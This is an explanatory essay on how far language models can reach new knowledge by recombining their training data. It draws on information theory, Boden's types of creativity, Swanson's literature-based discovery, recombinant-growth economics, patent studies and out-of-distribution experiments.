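# How Far New Knowledge Can Come from Recombining Training Data

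## What it means for knowledge to be new, recombined or in distribution

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, called the corpus, and then produces text of its own. The corpus includes books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code, most of it written by people. People disagree about whether such a program can reach knowledge that nobody had put into the corpus. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part comes from ambiguous terms. Someone who says that a model "only recombines what it has read" may be making a bold claim or almost no claim, depending on what counts as recombining and what counts as being in the text.

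### How a model learns, and from what

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that did come next would have received a little more probability. The penalty for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is close to zero when P is near 1 and grows as P falls. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of skill at using them. The corpus ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well and so moves the model away from pure imitation of text.

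Statisticians treat a corpus as a sample from a source that could have produced many other texts. The training distribution is an idealised description of that source, which assigns a probability to every text it might produce. Nobody can write it down, but it gives meaning to two common terms. A new text from the same source is in distribution, even if no one has written it before. A text from a different source is out of distribution. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from mathematics in *OMEGA*. They train a model to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular octagon, with sides along the octagon's sides and diagonals, and then ask for the same count in a twelve-sided figure. The same method works, but the training problems never reached that level of difficulty. Sun and colleagues can separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution problems sharply because they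 generated the problems themselves. The line is much harder to draw for a model whose corpus covers much of the internet, and outsiders seldom know what the corpus held.

### Four distances between a claim and a corpus

The phrase "in the data" covers at least four different situations. In the most direct one, the fact is written out. For example, a café's menu lists the price of a soda, so anyone who can read the menu can find the price.

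A claim can also be deducible from the corpus without appearing in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives an example from the logician Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. Once he hears the answer, he can hand over the espresso without asking, because only one possibility is left.

Claims that the corpus makes likely but does not guarantee are further from it. Forty rings in a tree stump are good evidence that the tree lived for about forty years. But such regularities have exceptions, so a careful person would want a planting record before relying heavily on that estimate.

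Finally, the corpus may leave a claim undetermined. For example, someone at home without a timetable can't work out just by thinking whether the local market is open this morning. The question is clear, but they have to go and look to answer it.

Implied knowledge covers the two middle cases, what follows from a text and what the text makes likely. A likely hypothesis needs further testing, while a valid deduction from true premises does not. Which case a conclusion falls into also depends on the background assumptions. The waiter's deduction works only if he is sure that each person ordered one drink. If he merely thinks so, his conclusion is only likely. Statisticians have ways to estimate the total probability of truths that a corpus never showed, which they call the missing mass.

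### Why "already in the data" does not mean within reach

A claim can follow from what is already known and still be very hard to reach. A short list of axioms and definitions already "contains" a large part of mathematics, in the sense that it implies the theorems. On standard formal accounts of knowledge, a person knows every logical consequence of what they know, but no real person does. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that he can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The form of a question also matters. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 with a little effort, but far fewer could find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers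 have the same content.

Aaronson illustrates how far away an answer can be with an argument from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. A computer can always determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length and checking whether any is a valid proof. If each symbol is a single bit, there are roughly 2^n strings to try, and for n = 1000 the search would take longer than the lifetime of the stars. Whether a much faster general method exists is, in essence, the P versus NP problem, and most specialists assume that none does.

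The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, shows how wide the gap can be between what follows from known mathematics and what mathematicians can prove. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The checkers also established that it needs no extra unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis therefore followed from accepted mathematics all along, but generations of mathematicians with that knowledge could not prove it.

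In the 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a statement by how much it rules out. A logical truth rules out nothing, so it scores zero, and on that measure a deduction seems to add nothing. They said they did not intend their theory to capture what a person gains from a deduction, which they called "psychological information". In mathematics, at least, every provable theorem was "already in the data" in this sense, but that gives no idea of how much work remains to prove it.

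### What computation can and cannot add

A theorem from information theory often appears at this point as a proof that models cannot produce anything new. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that somebody collected about it, and Y anything that a program computes from X alone. Write I(X; W) for the mutual information between X and W, which is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The data processing inequality states that

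I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Processing data, whether randomly or deterministically, cannot make them more informative about the world. If a blurred photograph did not capture the digits on a number plate, no filter can recover them, and any plausible digits a program fills in are guesses.

The inequality sets a real limit, which matters most for claims the corpus leaves undetermined. If the corpus carries no information about whether the market is open, a model cannot find out by thinking longer. But the limit applies to a given set of inputs, and a model that runs an experiment or looks something up gains a new input. The inequality also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a fact scrambled beyond practical recovery is as informative as the fact itself.

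Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the scrambling with intercepted messages. In Shannon's sense, an enemy's encrypted messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them. To anyone with an ordinary computer they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family V of prediction methods that it could actually run, and define usable information as

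I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where Y is now the thing to predict and H_V is the lowest expected penalty (the same −log P as in training) that any method in V can reach, first without X and then with it. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives back Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only programs that process ordinary language, the encrypted text scores about zero and the decrypted text scores well above it, so decryption has created usable information.

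Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, instead describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating new information. The disagreement is mostly about wording. Shannon's theorem still holds, because it applies to a different quantity from the one that processing can increase. The quantity that can increase is usually the one people care about when they ask what a model can discover.

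Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the idea further by separating structure from noise. Imagine an observer with a time budget T who wants the shortest total description of some data X. The description has two parts, a program P that models the data and the bits still needed to pin the data down once P is given. The best program P* minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

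where |P| is the program's length. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that this observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, meaning whatever still looks random.

Both can rise through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule involving only each cell and its two neighbours. The model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the model quickly learned to predict while absorbing little structure. Rule 30 produced output that looked like noise, and training made no progress. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as the computing budget grew, and the model absorbed a lot of structure, even though the rule is about as short to write down as the other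 two. AlphaZero similarly reached superhuman chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit on a page, but the trained network holds megabytes of learned strategy. Chess is a favourable case because its rules settle the value of every position. Self-play cannot supply facts that the rules don't determine, such as who won yesterday's tournament.

Predicting a text can require more than writing it did, which bears on a second common argument, that a model which imitates its training distribution perfectly can at best equal the people who produced it. A model that matches the source does achieve the lowest possible loss, but it may have to make inferences that the source did not. In the same work, Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that predicts the culprit's name near the end of a murder mystery has to work it out from the clues,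 whereas the author may simply have picked the murderer first. In their simplified version, a program drew a random table of transition probabilities for eight symbols, printed the table with part of it missing, and then printed a long sequence that followed the full table. Models trained on such data learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence, an inference that the program never performs.

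These worlds are small and artificial, and Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, not whether that structure helps with any given new task. Their chess experiment offers some evidence that it can. Models given the final board before predicting the moves acquired more structure than models that saw the moves first. The board-first models did equally well on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead, a task further from their training.

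### Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics often say that neural networks interpolate between training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. One way to make this precise is to treat each example as a point in space, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The convex hull of the training examples is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For pins in a flat board, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. Handling a new point counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

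Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that under this definition interpolation almost never happens. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and each added dimension brings more directions. They cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to one if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is below it. As a rough guide, that threshold is about eleven trillion points at d = 100, and even a tiny colour picture from the standard CIFAR collection has 3,072 dimensions. Interpolation also became rare as dimensions were added when they used a trained network's internal representation instead of raw pixels. With 10 randomly chosen dimensions of that representation,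 at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull in each of three image collections, but with 30 dimensions the share was 14% in one collection and 1% or less in the other two.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that this was the wrong space to look at. A network's last layer may have 128 units, but their activity can lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity to eight numbers, or in some cases four, the networks classified as accurately as before and most test images now lay inside the hull. Even so, closeness to particular training examples explained a network's correct classifications better than hull membership did.

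So the same sort of network extrapolates or interpolates depending on the coordinates, and both sides agree that the hull is a poor guide to performance. Their experiments used image classifiers, and there is no agreed space in which to plot a theorem or a drug hypothesis. Being outside the hull is also different from being outside the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) observes that complex data force a model outside the hull even when the test points come from the same source as the training points. A text can therefore be an "extrapolation" in the geometric sense and still be entirely in distribution. The useful evidence has to come from how models behave when a task changes in a known way.

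### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden sorts new ideas into three kinds by how they arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) gives the example of William Harvey describing the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and finds possibilities that its rules always allowed but nobody had explored. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, had to drop the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene was a ring. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the scheme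 in terms of search, where combination changes the source of a solution's parts, exploration changes the candidate solution, and transformation changes the rules for what may count as a solution.

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to mending a torn sleeve has had a creative idea, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. The distinction is awkward to apply to language models, because a model that writes the same comparison may be reproducing Shakespeare from its training data.

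Boden concedes that no clear line separates exploration from transformation. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't before, so someone has to judge whether the change was deep. In 2009, she also thought combination was the hardest of the three types for computers. Programs could easily produce combinations, but they lacked the world knowledge needed to pick out the interesting ones. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge, which is one reason the argument has moved on to transformation.

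"Recombination" here means making a new statement, method or object out of parts that already exist in the training data. It includes Boden's combinational creativity and the more modest skill of compositional generalisation, which is handling new combinations of parts that were each learned before. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Creativity* that compositional generalisation usually has a right answer. For example, someone who knows "black" and "dog" should understand "black dog". People judge creative combinations, which have no right answer, by how novel and useful they are, so a model could do well at one kind of recombination and badly at the other.

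The Riemann proof shows how hard it is to apply such labels to real work. Months before it appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. In Boden's terms, a new connection would be a combination, and a new type of mathematics would be closer to a transformation. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that when mathematicians took apart an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together. His first impression of the full proof was quite different, but specialists are still working through it.

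There are four competing views of what this means for language models. The first is that most discovery, including human discovery, is recombination, so a model that recombines well faces no special barrier. The second, more sceptical view is that models stay within their training distribution and fail on tasks outside it. The third is that the limit comes from the nature of discovery, which depends on new observations or new concepts, often through abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation. The fourth is that search takes a model beyond its data whenever there is a reliable checker, meaning anything that can distinguish a right candidate from a wrong one.

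## The view that most discovery is recombination

On the first of the four views, most discovery in both science and engineering combines things that already exist, and what looks like a leap is usually a combination that nobody had tried. Jones (2022) points out in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that Gutenberg's printing press brought together movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and the wine press. All of these existed before Gutenberg, and the press then became part of later inventions.

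If most discovery is recombination, a language model has an unusual advantage. Researchers have published roughly 100 million papers, according to Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), and nobody can read more than a small fraction of them, even within one discipline. A model can train on far more than any person could read, including work from fields whose researchers never talk to each other. This advantage matters only if the published literature contains valuable combinations that nobody has made, and if somebody can pick them out from the worthless ones. There is fairly good evidence that such combinations exist, but picking them out is much harder.

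### Fish oil, magnesium and the A-B-C method

Don Swanson, an information scientist, argued in 1986 that the scientific literature holds "undiscovered public knowledge". Specialists mostly read work in their own field, so two groups may each publish half of an answer without anyone noticing that the halves fit. Swanson's way of finding such cases is now called the A-B-C method. If some papers connect A with B, and a separate set connects B with C, then a connection between A and C is worth checking, provided nobody has proposed it before. This method founded the field of literature-based discovery, in which researchers link separate published findings to form new hypotheses.

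Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet* describes the steps. A few papers on Raynaud's (A) reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells less flexible (B). Swanson then searched the literature on those properties of blood for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some of these reported that dietary fish oil (C) made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. If both sets of papers were right, fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

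*FORUM* uses public databases to reconstruct a second chain that supports the same conclusion. Fish oil is rich in eicosapentaenoic acid, which makes platelets less likely to clump and increases the body's production of PGI3. PGI3 closely resembles PGI2, which widens blood vessels and which doctors use to treat Raynaud's.

Neither chain guarantees its conclusion. Thick blood might be a side effect of Raynaud's that doesn't contribute to the attacks, or the effect of fish oil might be too small to matter. The hypothesis was implied knowledge of the "likely" sort, so someone had to test it on patients.

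*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports such a test, in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled the available trials, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant effect from any nutritional supplement, though most of the trials were of poor quality. The field's founding success is therefore a reasonable hypothesis supported by one small,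 encouraging trial, and nobody has settled whether it is true.

Swanson's second example has held up somewhat better. In 1988 he noticed that magnesium deficiency causes symptoms like those of migraine, and proposed that magnesium supplements might relieve migraine. Nobody had cited the papers on the two conditions together. *Magnesium in Prevention and Therapy* describes a trial with 81 patients in which attacks became 41.6% less frequent on magnesium and 15.8% on placebo. A smaller trial of 20 women, summarised in *Non-Pharmacological Approaches for Migraine*, found no advantage over placebo in the number of attacks, though the women on magnesium reported less pain. According to *Magnesium and Migraine*, a 2016 analysis of ten trials of oral magnesium found that attacks became rarer and milder. The most recent analysis, *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues,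 2026), is less favourable. It combined 14 trials of various supplements and found that magnesium reduced severity by about 3.6 points on a ten-point scale, but its estimated effect on frequency, 0.8 fewer attacks a month, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Magnesium probably does help, then, and Swanson got there by reading.

### Did the method find the answers?

*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* argues that these cases have a serious problem because Swanson did not use any procedure to draw their topics from the literature. He had Raynaud's syndrome himself and often suffered from migraines. In 2006 he proposed that endurance athletes run a higher risk of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and he was a lifelong runner with chronic atrial fibrillation. The essay follows Ronald Kostoff and colleagues, who argued in 2009 that the method is better understood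 as a way to gather support for an existing hunch.

The objection matters because researchers can search in two ways. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks only for the B that would explain it. In open discovery, the researcher starts from A alone and has to find C among everything connected to any B. *EpiphaNet* describes the fish-oil discovery as a search that started from Raynaud's. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, however, states that Swanson did not use open discovery in either the Raynaud's or the migraine case. If that is correct, a good part of the discovery happened before the search began.

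Later researchers could test whether a program would find the same links without relying on a researcher's own experience of illness. The first results were discouraging. *Extending the mutual information measure* reports an open search that started from each disease and ranked every indirectly connected topic by the number of links it shared with the disease. Magnesium ranked 166th for migraine, and fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's. A more refined statistical score made both ranks worse.

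Better filtering improved fish oil's ranking. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a system that searched only records from before 1986 and used a trained classifier to discard unhelpful linking concepts. This filter, together with a restriction on the types of concept allowed, cut the number of linking concepts from 1,852 to 47, and under the better of two ranking rules fish oil rose from 128th place to 45th. That answers part of the objection, since the link was in the old literature and a program could bring it fairly near the top. But the system's builders knew which answer they wanted to see rise. According to Elicit, the field has mostly tested its methods on Swanson's few discoveries for more than three decades, so a method can look good just because it does well on fish oil. Nobody knows how many of the 44 topics ranked above fish oil were worth a trial.

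### More combinations than anyone can test

Good links rank so far down these lists because there are so many possible pairs. A collection of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one million facts give about 500 billion. If only one pair in 100 million is valuable, the collection holds about 5,000 discoveries. But a person who spent one minute on each pair, without stopping, would need about 950,000 years to check them all, or roughly 190 years per discovery. These numbers are invented, but the job would still not be feasible if they were ten or a hundred times more favorable.

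A computer that evaluated a million pairs a second would finish in under six days, but accuracy would be a problem. If it identified every valuable pair and wrongly approved only one in a thousand of the others, an excellent record for a human expert, its shortlist would contain about 500 million pairs, of which only 5,000 were good. A laboratory would have to test about 100,000 candidates for each good one. For half of the shortlist to be good, the computer could wrongly approve only about one bad pair in 100 million.

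Proposing obvious hypotheses is an easy way to be right more often. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners writing for the OECD, give the example of the steroid dexamethasone. If it helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may well help too, but no specialist needs a program to suggest that. Other things being equal, surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true, so a filter tuned only for accuracy will tend to discard the surprising ones that made the search worthwhile.

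Economists ran into the same selection problem when they tried to explain growth. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each success becomes available for further crosses. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a simplified version, which can be put in symbols. Let A(t) be the number of ideas in period t, let C(A) = A(A − 1)/2 be the number of pairs they form, and let p be the share of pairs that turn out to work. If researchers test every new pair,

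A(t+1) = A(t) + p × [C(A(t)) − C(A(t−1))],

where the subtraction removes pairs that they tested earlier. Start with 100 ideas and let p be 1%. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks unremarkable for a while and then explodes, with about 1.6 million untested pairs in period five and 153 million in period six.

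Testing costs money, however. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That covers period five easily and falls far short in period six. From then on, researchers test as many pairs as they can afford. With a research budget R and a cost c per test, the equation becomes

A(t+1) = A(t) + p × R(t)/c.

The number of available pairs no longer affects growth, so adding more raw ideas doesn't speed it up, while a bigger budget, a cheaper test or a higher success rate does. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, and much less by our capacity to generate them. The model also gives a reason why growth has been fairly steady rather than explosive over the past century. If new technologies produce income, and a constant share of that income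 goes into research, then the stock of ideas grows at a constant rate.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) get the same long, slow start and sudden take-off from a model in which people combine or modify existing goods, and they use it to explain the Industrial Revolution. The fit with history is suggestive, but these models assume that new ideas come from combining old ones. They therefore show what would follow if the view were true, and cannot be evidence that it is.

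Jones builds on Weitzman's model by dropping the assumption that an idea either works or doesn't. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations, George Akerlof reportedly objected that most combinations must be like "chicken ice cream". Jones therefore gives each recipe a random productivity and counts only the best recipe so far. After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K. Suppose good recipes are rare in such a way that the chance of a productivity above x is e^(−θx), where θ sets how quickly the chances fall. The record is then roughly

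(log K)/θ,

which means that doubling the number of recipes raises the record by only a fixed step, (log 2)/θ. Since N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, the record rises in proportion to N, the number of ingredients, even though the number of recipes has exploded. In this model an astronomical number of combinations buys a steady but quite ordinary rate of progress.

Even that requires someone to evaluate all 2^N recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* suggests treating this evaluation as a cheap first sorting before any costly research starts, and compares it to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which he wrote that useless combinations never even entered his mind. Nobody knows quite how a trained mind does this, and a machine would need to take over this part of the job most of all. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI in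 this role, predicting which combinations are worth trying. Trying every combination is not feasible, because 266 ideas can be combined, in groups of any size, in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe.

### What language models add to the search

Language models contain a good deal of information about which ideas are obvious, nonsensical or already familiar, and older systems had very little of it. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) uses this information to filter candidate links. Such filtering is needed, since one earlier system that the paper cites found 2,740,314 paths between 35 compounds from the plant *Xanthium* and three types of diabetes. In the hybrid system, a language model extracts statements such as "this drug treats that disease" from abstracts. The ordinary A-B-C method then joins the statements into candidates, and the language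 model discards those that are already common knowledge. The system does not use the model to propose new links directly, because earlier attempts at this produced suggestions that had little technical depth and often fell back on established facts.

*SKiM-GPT* uses a language model to assess a hypothesis against the abstracts relevant to each link in its chain. On 14 hypotheses about diseases, genes and drugs, its scores agreed closely with those of four biologists (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That is useful if expert time is scarce, but agreement with biologists does not guarantee that the scores are correct. The user also still supplies the hypothesis, so this is again closed discovery, though the reading is faster.

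Baricitinib, an arthritis drug, is probably the best medical counterexample to the "hunch" objection. In late January 2020, the company BenevolentAI used machine learning and a database of relationships drawn from the literature to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. According to Elicit, the search took two days and narrowed 378 candidates to six, from which the researchers chose baricitinib. In a clinical trial, patients on the drug recovered faster and fewer died, and US regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. The researchers already knew which disease they wanted to treat because of the pandemic, and nobody needed to suspect baricitinib beforehand. But people still decided what kind of drug to look for and made the final choice partly on safety.

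Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on language models, is a case closer to free invention. Given background on a research problem, it proposed five hypotheses about how genes move between viruses that infect bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a result that the scientists testing it had already confirmed in years of unpublished laboratory work. The selection is impressive because the system proposed only five hypotheses and ranked the right one first. However, the scientists had chosen a question that they knew had an interesting answer.

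It is hard to say how often recombination leads to discoveries. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups in literature-based discovery, some of them confirmed by experiments, and report that biologists have made little use of the field's tools. In October 2025, Elicit could still find few real biomedical discoveries by language models. Much stronger examples of recombination have since come from mathematics, such as the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check a proof like that, whereas a proposed treatment has to be tested in a trial with patients.

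### Counting combinations in patents and papers

The broadest evidence that people discover things by recombination comes from patents. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. In the study, 77% of patents carried at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% by the end of the period.

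They also counted how often a patent brought in a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. The relation was close to a straight line over almost two centuries:

ΔC = 0.6 ΔP,

where ΔP is the number of additional patents and ΔC the number of additional combinations. About 60% of patents therefore introduced a new combination and about 40% reused an old one. Meanwhile, the arrival of new codes slowed sharply after about 1870. Inventors kept producing new combinations from a stock of parts that was growing much more slowly.

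These figures are good evidence that inventors recombine a great deal, but they depend on the counting method. Jones cites work by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues that found the share of US patents based on a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades, while Youn and colleagues found a constant 60%. New combinations can also join closely related technologies. About half of recent patents with several codes have all of them in a single broad class of technology. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

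For scientific papers, the best-known study is by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, who in 2013 looked at unusual combinations in the earlier work that papers cite. According to Youn and colleagues' summary, it found that high-impact papers combine atypical and conventional knowledge. If so, a program that proposed only the strangest combinations would be looking for the wrong kind of combination. But impact measures the attention a paper received, and a reference list is a poor record of how its authors got the idea.

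Examiners used more than one code to describe the novelty of 77% of patents, but that doesn't mean 77% of invention is recombination. A shorter list of codes would lower the figure and a more detailed list would raise it. If the parts were letters of the alphabet, every book would be a recombination. The patent office also creates a code only once it recognises a technology as distinct, and then applies it to older patents, so recent inventions may contain new parts that don't have a code yet. Literature-based discovery doesn't show what share of discovery is recombination either. It has a short list of published successes, but no count of the links that people tried and dropped or of the discoveries they made in other ways.

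Even a better list of codes would leave a further difficulty. An instrument that uses a superconductor rightly counts as a combination, but before anyone could combine superconductors with anything, someone had to cool a metal in a laboratory and notice that its electrical resistance had disappeared.

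## The view that models stay within their training distribution

The case for recombination depends on a language model's ability to combine parts it has never seen together, which sceptics doubt. They think a model learns patterns that hold for its training examples and others much like them, and that its performance collapses on tasks unlike those examples. If they are right, a high score may mean only that the test resembled the training data.

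The way models learn gives some reason to expect them to stay within their training distribution. Training penalises a model only for poor predictions on text from that distribution. Suppose one network has learned long multiplication, while another has learned shortcuts that give the right answer for numbers of up to three digits. If the training data contain no numbers above three digits, both networks receive the same penalty, and the training objective does not favour the one that can also multiply five-digit numbers correctly.

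People use this argument to support two different claims. The first is that a model's accuracy falls as tasks get further from its training data, which a lot of experimental evidence supports. The second is that a model cannot go beyond its training data at all, which would need much more evidence than those experiments provide.

### Sine waves and long multiplication

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) ran a clean test by using numbers instead of language. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about a billion sequences. Each sequence listed points from the graph of one function, and the model had to predict the next value. In one version, every function was either a straight line or a wave.

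The trained model predicted lines and waves well. The researchers then gave it points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions stayed reasonable when one of the two dominated the sum, but became erratic when both contributed substantially. The model also handled waves whose frequency was fairly rare in the training data, and failed only when the frequency was so extreme that the data contained almost no examples.

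This is good evidence that accuracy falls with distance from the training data, but the model had only 9.5 million weights and was trained on just two families of functions. None of its training examples showed that functions can be added. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that broad coverage matters, and leave open whether their result applies to language.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To rule out lack of practice as the cause, they trained the older GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of them four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on bigger ones.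 The pattern was the same when they trained it on the full written working, and when they trained it for far longer, at a cost of $50,000 for a single run.

When the model answered a new problem correctly, the partial calculations it needed had usually appeared more often in training than when it answered wrongly. In one test on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size the model had not been trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. This looks more like matching remembered pieces than carrying out a method.

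Dziri and colleagues add an argument about long calculations. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting all n steps right is

(1 − ε)^n.

With an error rate ε of 1% per step, a 100-step calculation succeeds about 37% of the time and a 500-step one less than 1% of the time. But if ε falls to 0.01%, the 500-step calculation succeeds about 95% of the time. A model that catches some of its own mistakes will do better, so the formula shows how reliable a model must be to complete a calculation of a given length, without setting a fixed limit on that length.

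The models in these tests also had to carry out every step themselves. The appendix of *Faith and Fate* includes a short Python program for long multiplication, and a model that can write and run such a program does not need to work through the steps. Similar programs are common in the training data, but the program gives correct products even for numbers that appear nowhere in that data.

### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

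Sun and colleagues built their OMEGA problems around Boden's three kinds of creativity, which lets them compare different ways of going beyond the training data. For each setting, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with RL on 1,000 problems.

The exploratory tests used harder versions of the practised problems, and the training often carried over to them. In Zebra Logic, where clues determine who lives in which house, the model started at 30%. It gained 61 percentage points on puzzles as hard as the practised ones and 53 on harder ones. Geometry improved by 31 points at the practised difficulty but by only 8 on harder problems. For greatest common divisors, training on the four easiest levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

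In the compositional tests, the model was trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that needed both. Training raised its score on one skill, rotating polygons, by nearly 70 points from 13%, but most of the combined problems improved by no more than a few points. Problems that combined closely related skills improved more, with gains of 7.5 and 15 points for the two strongest pairs.

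The transformative tests looked like the problems the model had trained on but needed a different method. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting about the rank of a matrix, accuracy on the test problems fell by 30 points from 70% before training, because RL had strengthened a method that did not work on them.

That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the training rewarded a familiar method on problems where it always succeeded, and nothing encouraged the model to keep using alternatives. The required methods were also already known in mathematics. One test equation, for example, can be solved with a substitution that algebraists have known for a long time. "Transformative" here means giving up a practised method for a less obvious one, which is much easier than changing the rules of a field, as Boden uses the term. The failures show that the model selected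 poorly among known methods, but they don't show whether a model could invent a new one.

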